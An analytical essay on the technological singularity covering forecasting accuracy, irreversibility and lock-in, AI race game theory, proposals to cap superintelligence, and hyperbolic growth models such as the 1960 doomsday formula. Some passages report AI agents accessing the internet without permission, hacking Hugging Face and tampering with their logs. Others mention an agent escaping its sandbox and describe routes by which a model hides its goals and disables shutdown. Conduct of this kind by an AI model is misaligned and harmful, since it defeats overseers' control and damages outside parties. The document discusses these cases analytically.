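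In his 2005 book, Kurzweil asks how people whose brains perform between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second could imagine what a civilisation performing 10^60 would think and do. On his figures, a single brain would need at least 10^41 seconds to match one second of that civilisation's computing, more than 10^23 times the present age of the universe. He answers that human thinking is powerful enough for "meaningful insights" into the singularity, just as physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without entering one.

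Kurzweil's comparison with black holes is a good reply to the claim that nobody can know anything about what lies beyond the singularity, but a weaker defence of his particular promises. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have a precise theory, which they have tested outside and which gives no sign of failing at the horizon. The closest thing to such a theory in Kurzweil's argument is also physics, which can support forecasts of what a civilisation would be able to do. It might show, for instance, that there would be enough energy and machinery to feed everyone. Whether everyone is fed also depends on what those who control the machinery choose, and according to the unpredictability argument, we cannot predict the choices of superhuman minds.

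Promises of abundance or long life, like predictions of extinction, need a premise about the goals of the minds in charge. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so that those minds will still be human, with human wishes. If he is wrong about that, the promises could fail even if his forecast of capability is entirely correct.

In 2024 Kurzweil gave another answer, writing that he uses the word "singularity" because people cannot comprehend such a change "with our current level of intelligence", but that they will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens. On this view the horizon recedes as people approach it. Vinge had partly agreed in 1998, when he accepted that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon instead of a singularity. But he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, and doubted that it was right to describe it as "us"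 moving along to better things. Kurzweil's answer also doesn't help people who have to decide now whether to hasten the singularity, because their minds have not yet been enhanced.

### Whether foresight is getting shorter

If a barrier to prediction is approaching, forecasts should already be getting worse. Vinge suggested an early sign of this in 1993. When he began writing science fiction in the 1960s, a radical idea seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, but thirty years later it seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might be losing his imagination as he got older.

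Scored forecasts are better evidence, because a researcher can compare each with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the largest relevant set in a tournament it ran between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included specialists in the subjects covered and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

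Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to four outcomes that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

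| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models helped to produce all four outcomes, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, but every miss was in the same direction, and the superforecasters missed by more despite their excellent general record.

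The same people made large errors in the opposite direction about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Large errors are normal in forecasts of young technologies, even when no superhuman intelligence is involved, so the errors about AI are not by themselves a sign of an approaching horizon.

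Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the formula either. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, one would expect the formula to do worse in a world where old models had to be discarded. The tournament also gives little basis for choosing whose longer-term forecasts to believe, because participants' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their estimates of existential risk.

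Forecasts over a single year have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from a survey of predictions for 2025 was about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. The people and questions were different, and one year is easier to forecast than three, so this is not evidence that foresight improved after 2022.

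To test whether foresight is shortening, researchers would have to repeatedly ask comparable questions with the same lead time and check whether the errors grew. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun something close to this. *Introducing LEAP* announced its three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the first repeat of a question from the summer of 2025. A changed answer shows that people have revised their expectations, but researchers can't tell whether they have become less accurate until the outcome is known. More questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030, so researchers will be able to compare three-year forecasts with eight-year ones.

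AI systems now make forecasts themselves, which bears on Kurzweil's reply that foresight will grow along with intelligence. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of predictions about future events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published the same month, rated the best AI systems slightly below the best professionals and predicted that they would catch up in about six months. A few leading superforecasters said they were no longer confident of outperforming AI.

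Part of the comparison is in dispute. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, so they can get a respectable score by copying it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test did worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it, including the AI system that the institute ranked above the superforecasters. Good Judgment, whose business depends on superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining them with AI instead of replacing them.

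AI forecasters weaken the premise that people must match a mind's intelligence to predict it. A club chess player can find out a champion program's next move by running a copy of it. People could similarly consult a forecaster more intelligent than themselves if they had grounds to trust it. But ForecastBench's questions are about a world that people still largely run. An AI forecasting the decisions of equally capable AIs would be like an onlooker at a match between equals, where the rating formula gives each side an expected score of one half.

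## What it would mean for the change to be irreversible

Besides being impossible to undo, stop or steer, a change can be irreversible in a fourth sense, called lock-in, if it fixes a society's values or institutions for a very long time.

Nobody could now undo the spread of farming. Before farming began, about 12,000 years ago, everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and the world's population was probably a few million. More than eight billion people are alive today, and wild food could feed only a small fraction of them. Yet individual communities could stop farming. Polynesian farmers who settled the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, about 500 years ago found them too cold for their tropical crops and went back to hunting and gathering. Farmers also kept control of what they grew, and farming did not lock in one kind of society, since farming peoples have lived under kings, emperors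 and elected assemblies.

A society can give up a technology it still knows how to use, although people often say that nobody can undo a technology because nobody can unlearn it. The Chatham settlers knew how to farm when they gave it up. The rest of the world keeps farming because so many people depend on it. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, while its engineers still knew how to build them. Knowledge can also fade when nobody uses it. In the 2000s the US government needed years to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. AI would be harder to forget, because researchers publish many of their methods and anyone who has a trained model can copy it, but people who remembered how to build superintelligence could still decide not to.

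The table gives a case for each sense in which the other kinds of irreversibility were absent or much weaker.

| Sense | Example | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | Farming | Communities could stop farming, choose their crops and change their institutions |
| Nobody can stop it | The race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914 | Each navy chose its own designs, and in 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to scrap dozens of large warships |
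| Nobody can steer it | The first balloon flights, in 1783 | The crew went wherever the wind took them, but they could land and go home by road |
| Lock-in | China's civil service examinations, which lasted, with interruptions, from about the seventh century to 1905 | Emperors suspended and revived them, and the government finally abolished them by decree |

Britain and Germany could have ended the battleship race if they had reached an agreement and trusted each other to keep it, but neither government could have stopped it alone. The examinations lasted some 1,300 years before they ended, so lock-in is a matter of degree.

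### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further push moves a system to a new state, and removing the push does not move it back. A short equation shows how this can happen:

dx/dt = x − x³ + a

Here x is the state of the system, a is an outside push, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The system rests wherever that rate is zero. With no push (a = 0), it can rest at x = −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, meaning x returns to them after a small disturbance. At 0 any disturbance grows, as it does for a ball balanced on a hilltop.

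Suppose the system starts at −1 and someone changes the push slowly, waiting each time for x to settle.

| Action | a | Where x settles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 |
| Push | 0.3 | −0.79 |
| Push a little harder | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| Remove the push | 0 | 1 |
| Push the other way | −0.3 | 0.79 |
| Push a little harder that way | −0.4 | −1.16 |

Raising a from 0 to 0.3 moves x by only about 0.2, but the next 0.1 moves it by almost 2. This happens because every resting state satisfies a = x³ − x. For negative x, x³ − x has a maximum of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x ≈ −0.58. Once a exceeds that maximum, no resting state remains on the negative side, and x rises to the upper one. By symmetry, a must fall below about −0.385 before x drops back.

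The jump in this model is finite and takes time, and a strong enough push in the opposite direction reverses it. If a rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and stays there, x needs about 16 units of time to reach 0. If someone removes the push before then, x slides back to −1. People who cross a threshold may therefore have a period in which they can still retreat easily, after which they have to push much harder.

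For technology, x might be the share of AI research that AI systems do without close human supervision, and a might be the commercial and military pressure to automate it. The AI company Anthropic has measured something like x. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figures for research and development (R&D). AI systems completed 1 per cent of this work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

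Growth from 1 to 26 per cent does not reveal a tipping point, because it fits either equation. In dx/dt = a − x, the only resting state is x = a, so x rises and falls with the pressure a. To tell the two equations apart, researchers would need to measure the pressure to automate and see whether the share fell again when that pressure eased. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Chan and colleagues discuss a threshold at which AI research would speed itself up, but it may still be possible to stop a process that is accelerating.

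### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors. In his view, laws or customs against such advances only ensure "that someone else will get them first".

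This reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build superintelligence, and each values the outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 3 | 1 |
| Country builds | 4 | 2 |

A country does better by building whatever its rival does, getting 4 rather than 3 if the rival refrains and 2 rather than 1 if the rival builds. So both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. An agreement with inspections and penalties can change this. If the penalty for building is 2 points, a country that builds gets 2 when its rival refrains and 0 when its rival builds. Refraining still gets it 3 and 1, so it does better by refraining in both cases.

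Fear can also change the decision, contrary to Vinge's remark about governments. Suppose that superintelligence, whoever builds it, has a probability q of escaping control and leaving both countries with nothing. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − q) on average, which is less than 3 if q is above one quarter. A country will now refrain if it trusts its rival to refrain, but it will still build if it expects its rival to build, because it faces the danger either way and would rather not also fall behind. Frightened governments therefore need a way to check on each other, and Vinge's argument is strongest where they have none.

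Competition is also a reason Vinge doubted that people could steer the change. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge compared this to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for them. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to freedom. Designers might instead build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous designs. If governments could restrain competition, developers could use the safer designs without falling behind.

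Vinge thought that people could not stop the singularity but could influence it before it started. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small disturbance can set off, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

### Technologies that people have restrained

Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can has no deadline, so no delay could disprove it. His claim that banning a technology merely means that someone else will get it is easier to test, at least for technologies in general.

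Human cloning fits Vinge's argument badly. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then prohibited human cloning, but others, including the United States, have no national ban. The company Clonaid said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody has credibly reported one since. The technical obstacles have shrunk, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys with a version of the same method. But a country that cloned people would gain little over its rivals, so this case tests the argument only weakly.

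Biological weapons had more obvious military uses. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing and stockpiling them, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. This is close to what Vinge predicted, and the convention had no inspectors who might have discovered the programme. Even so, most states have not built biological weapons. They are hard to aim, slow to act and liable to infect the side that uses them, so states with nuclear or conventional weapons lose little by giving them up.

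Nuclear power offered a large economic advantage, yet many countries slowed its expansion without any treaty. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent in 2024. Construction costs rose, accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 frightened the public, and coal and gas were cheap. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and China has built dozens of reactors. Public opposition and high costs can hold back a valuable technology in some countries for decades, but the countries that want it will keep using and developing it.

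People who think AI is different reply that its advantages are much greater and that it has no good substitute. OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a version of this argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that stopping superintelligence would be difficult because the benefits were so large, the cost of building it was falling every year and more developers were entering the field. They added that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even that might not work.

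The reply is right about the historical cases, since none involved something that could improve nearly every other technology. But the size of AI's advantages does not settle whether people could restrain it. In the example of the two countries, greater advantages make building AI more tempting, but greater danger also gives the countries more reason to reach an agreement. How easily inspectors could detect cheating also matters. The Soviet Union could hide biological weapons work in laboratories that looked civilian, but training the most capable AI models is harder to hide because it takes large data centres that use a lot of electricity. If falling costs let developers do the same work in small facilities, inspectors will lose that advantage.

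### Lock-in and closing windows

A society could keep control of its machines and still get locked in. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. New technologies and political developments would then force people to make "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession". They argue that the outcome depends on more than whether AI systems share human goals, because somebody would still have to settle what rights digital minds should have, who owns resources in space and who commands the machines.

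They use dictatorship to show how lock-in could happen. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems loyal to the dictator did those jobs, nobody inside the state could abandon him, and an automated army could suppress an uprising. He would completely control the technology, so this kind of lock-in is almost the opposite of losing control to machines. It would also outlast him if he instructed the systems to keep enforcing the same rules after his death.

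MacAskill and Moorhouse do not require lock-in to be absolute. They count a stable worldwide totalitarian regime as a major challenge even if a revolution remains possible but very unlikely. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If an automated army reduced that yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. No government has yet had such an army, so nobody has measured how much it would reduce the chance of the regime falling.

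MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these decisions cannot always be put off until superintelligent AI can advise on them, because some challenges arrive before such AI does and some opportunities to act close early. A constitutional rule against automated police, for example, would be much easier to pass before a government had them than afterwards.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues gave a similar warning about AI research itself, writing that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The 22 authors include the influential AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they were writing in a personal capacity.

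The paper names three dangers: AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and whoever has the best systems could escape the checks that other states, companies or branches of government now provide. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, warns that superintelligent systems might "irreversibly escape human control". The third danger is closer to lock-in.

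Chan and colleagues expect the window to close mainly because legislation is slow. In one of their scenarios, AI progress eventually runs ten times as fast as it does today. If that pace held, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress at today's rate. They therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them when the evidence justifies it. These measures include limits on how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, ways to pause particular research in data centres, and tools for verifying agreements between countries. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

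The warning applies only if the gains from automating AI research reach the level that would trigger an explosion. The authors think the gains have not yet reached that level but are probably approaching it. They add that people might have more time, because AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, and because experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow its effects on the wider world.

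Their example of lost control is an incident at OpenAI. The company had about 1,200 AI agents working separately on tests of their hacking ability. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. For a time, OpenAI was not steering its own systems. The authors say more capable systems might achieve lasting escape, forming networks outside their operators' computers that people struggle to contain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar route, in which a model hides its goals until it has copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down, leaving people unable to steer or stop it.

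The policy research organisation RAND has advised the US government to keep its options open because nobody knows which path to superintelligence is best, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*. The strategy includes investing in AI safety and building technology to verify possible agreements. It also aims to secure an American advantage over rivals. These aims could conflict, since a country that wants to stay ahead has a reason to refuse the agreements it has prepared to verify.

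### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI laboratories agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they were not asking for a permanent halt. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had stressed how hard it would be to stop superintelligence from being built.

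Under the proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want all laboratories to follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind, which is the problem Vinge described.

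They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one fifth, its perplexity falls to 5. The measure is convenient because researchers can calculate it for any model on the same text, but it is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people because it does not show whether a model can break into a computer or deceive its supervisors. Further training can also improve a model's ability at such tasks without improving its text prediction, so a company could gain dangerous abilities while staying below the limit.

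Constantin also reports that the proposal does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In the example of the two countries, inspections and penalties make it worthwhile to refrain, and the proposal does not yet have either.

AI companies have shown that they can voluntarily pause development. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a competitive disadvantage, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment in which the company was training it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly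 to improve its security and the model's alignment with human goals. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

A week later Altman himself made the connection with the singularity, telling a podcast that "we are on the eve of the singularity" and that laboratories would need common limits on how AI improves itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). According to Sanders, Altman was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He did not think the limits would have to be permanent, because he expected people to become smarter too. Someone who believed that nobody could stop or slow the singularity would have no reason to ask for such limits.

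The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence against Vinge, because each company chose its own pause and could end it at any time. A shared limit would be a much better test, especially if it held when one laboratory could gain a large lead by breaking it. Nobody has yet run that test. If such limits are feasible, people can still stop the singularity, however close it may be, and in that sense it is not yet irreversible.

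## Growth curves and whether they reach a singularity

Arguments that technology is accelerating towards a singularity depend partly on the shape of its growth. The table gives the four shapes that writers use most. In each equation, x is the size of whatever is growing, k is a constant that sets the pace, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The growth rate is dx/dt divided by x, usually given as a percentage per year.

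| Curve | Equation | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | Stays the same |
| Double-exponential | dx/dt = kx(1 + ln x) | Rises by a fixed amount each time x doubles |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | Doubles each time x doubles |
| Logistic | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L) | Falls towards zero as x nears a ceiling, L |

The term ln x is the natural logarithm of x, which goes up by about 0.69 whenever x doubles.

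The next table shows one curve of each kind. All four start at 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 11.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 | 2.33 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 | 2.52 |
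| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | No value | 5.22 |
| 50 | 148 | About 10^64 | No value | 10.6 |

The hyperbola becomes infinite at year 10 and has no value after that. The double-exponential curve grows enormously but has a finite value at every date.

### Why a hyperbola reaches infinity

Dividing both sides of the exponential equation by x gives dx/x = k dt. Adding up the changes from a starting value x₀ (integrating, in mathematical terms) gives:

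ln(x/x₀) = kt

For x to become infinite, the left side must become infinite, so t must too. Likewise, with k = 0.1, each doubling takes about 6.9 years, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time.

For the hyperbola, the same steps give dx/x² = k dt, and then:

1/x₀ − 1/x = kt

As x grows without limit, 1/x shrinks to zero, and the left side never exceeds 1/x₀. So x reaches infinity at t = 1/(kx₀), which is year 10 in the table. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the infinitely many doublings take only 10 years in total.

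Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, considers the general equation dx/dt = kxⁿ, in which x reaches infinity at a finite date whenever n is greater than 1. The date depends heavily on n. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1, the singularity is 10 years away when n is 2, 100 years when n is 1.1, and 1,000 years when n is 1.01. Someone who knew only that growth was slightly faster than exponential could hardly date the singularity.

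A rising growth rate is also not enough to produce a singularity. The growth rate of the double-exponential curve rises forever, but too slowly for the doubling times to add up to a finite number of years.

### Walsh's objection and the "knee" of the curve

AI researcher Toby Walsh opens his case against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) with two points he calls mathematical quibbles. One is that many advocates argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

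This objection does not refute Kurzweil's forecast, because exponential growth could still transform human life and he wrote that growth rates would remain finite. But it does remove one way of dating the singularity. A hyperbolic growth curve fitted to data becomes infinite at a particular date, while someone who argues from an exponential has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and defend that choice.

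Kurzweil also wrote of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. The point where the line on a chart seems to turn sharply upwards depends on where the chart ends. Suppose something doubles every year, and someone plots ten years of it on a chart just tall enough for the final value. At year 7 the line is only an eighth of the way up, so growth seems to take off around then. If the same person plots twenty years, the line is an eighth of the way up at year 17, and the first ten years look flat.

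The curve 2^t has no knee, because 2^(t+10) equals 1,024 × 2^t. Any ten years of the curve are an exact copy of the ten years before, on a vertical scale 1,024 times as large. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, the curve is a straight line.

People may still have good reason to notice an exponential trend in a particular year. Demand for electricity from data centres could grow at a steady exponential rate for decades and become a political crisis in the year it exceeded the power grid's capacity. That year would be important because of the grid's limit, even though the demand curve had kept the same shape.

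Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. For example, if a chess program's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold every year, the odds grow exponentially, but its Elo rating rises by a steady 400 points a year. Both numbers describe the same improvement. Intelligence, unlike population, has no agreed unit, so a claim that it will grow exponentially or hyperbolically means little until someone specifies the scale.

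### The population forecast of 1960

In November 1960 *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They noted that fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. But they suggested that, because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive. In that case, the growth rate would rise with population size.

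They tested the idea on 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had dN/dt proportional to about the 2.01th power of the population N, which is very nearly the hyperbolic equation. In terms of the year t, their formula was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Since the exponent 0.99 is almost 1, the formula puts the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. It typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7 per cent. It also implies that each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 and would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

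The choice of 13 November as the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, giving a range of 2021 to 2032.

Annoyed demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby, according to a *Science* retrospective excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, but it did well for more than thirty years. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

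| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, population was slightly ahead of schedule. It fell below the curve soon afterwards. The growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at about the time the paper came out, but population was above the curve in those years, so slower growth took about three decades to bring it below. Anyone who checked the formula only against population totals would have thought in 1990 that it was still working.

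Population stopped following the curve because birth rates fell. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This criticism is true of the formula but less fair to the rest of the paper. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would need to cut the birth rate by about half. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

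By the predicted date, the worry had reversed. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the world's population at about 8.3 billion and reported that demographers in dozens of countries were concerned about falling birth rates. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) described an analysis concluding that women worldwide were probably already having too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking.

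The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026, called the failed equation "a cautionary tale" about extrapolating from exceptional periods of history. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, replies that von Foerster meant it as one. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, recalls that he wanted to show how badly extrapolation works for systems that can regulate themselves. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper supports this reading, since it says that population will approach infinity *if* it continues to grow as it had for two thousand years. The data established the past growth, but its continuation was an additional premise, which turned out to be false.

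### Later models

The 1960 formula described population growth but gave only a loose explanation for it. Andrey Korotayev and colleagues later proposed a mechanism, which Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, summarises in two equations:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here N is population, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants. The equation for N describes logistic growth with a ceiling, bT, that rises with technology, because better technology can feed more people. The equation for T is based on the assumption that more people make more inventions, and that existing technology helps them do so. Over time, N and T settle into a fixed proportion. The product NT is then proportional to N², so population follows a hyperbola.

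This model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. That is limited evidence for the model, because many steeply rising curves would fit such a steeply rising series well, and the early population figures are rough reconstructions. The model's main advantage is that it shows which assumption failed. It assumes that people have more children when they have more resources, which became increasingly untrue from the 1960s.

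Heylighen suggests that the feedback may have continued in another form, because healthier and better-educated people can each invent more. The hyperbolic growth may therefore have moved from the number of people to what he calls "human potential". He concedes that this is difficult to quantify. Until someone specifies how to measure it, nobody can check whether it follows a hyperbola. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, concludes that the same slowdown cancelled the singularity by cutting the supply of new researchers, though he thinks AI might restore it by letting money buy research directly.

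Kendiukhov's model leaves out population. While human engineers design AI, its level A grows according to dA/dt = kIA, where I is human intelligence. Since I is constant, this growth is exponential. Once A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering, so A replaces I and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA², whose solution is a hyperbola.

To illustrate the model, Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a stand-in for intelligence and assumes that it doubles every 18 months. If the brain is 100 times as powerful as the best computer, AI catches up in about 10 years and reaches infinity about 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in that ratio moves the date by only about five years, which makes the forecast seem robust.

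But the estimates of the brain's power that he cites range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and he compares them with a computer that performs 10¹⁷. If the highest estimate is right, AI would need about 40 years to catch up. If the lowest is right, computers were already about 3,000 times as powerful as the brain when he wrote, and the hyperbolic phase should have begun. It had not, because processing speed alone does not enable a computer to design better AI. The model describes what would follow if AI took over its own design and each gain in ability sped up progress in proportion, but its dates are based on hardware power, which cannot be used to predict when either condition will be met.

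In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, the physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) model growth as a process in which people or nature combine existing things into new ones. They fit hyperbolas to world population, economic output and two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation. The fitted milestone rates become infinite in 2027 and 2029. US patents, the most direct record of invention in their data, have grown only exponentially since about 1900. Patents are an imperfect measure of technology, but this result does not support the idea that technology itself is growing hyperbolically.

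Bellina and colleagues also show that the infinity depends on treating time as continuous. Suppose the hyperbola that starts at 1 changes only once a year, growing by a tenth of the square of its current size. At year 10, when the continuous version is infinite, this one has reached only 6.1. Its growth is still explosive, passing 16,000 at year 15 and 26 million at year 16, but it remains finite every year. Real populations and inventions also grow in separate steps, as the demographers' remark about pregnancy implied.

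### What a fitted date could mean

Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so people who fit a hyperbola have to interpret the date at which the curve does. Some take it as the approximate date of a great transition. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this to phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. In the theory, some quantities become infinite at a critical temperature, and real materials change abruptly there. Heylighen similarly expects the internet to turn humanity and its machines into a "global brain".

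Other writers conclude that growth must slow before the predicted date. For population this was certain, because a finite planet cannot hold infinitely many people. The formula therefore had to fail by November 2026, but it did not indicate when. The growth rate stopped rising about sixty years before that date. Bellina and colleagues explain that these simple models leave out whatever slows growth, such as a shortage of resources, so the date they produce cannot show when the slowdown will begin.

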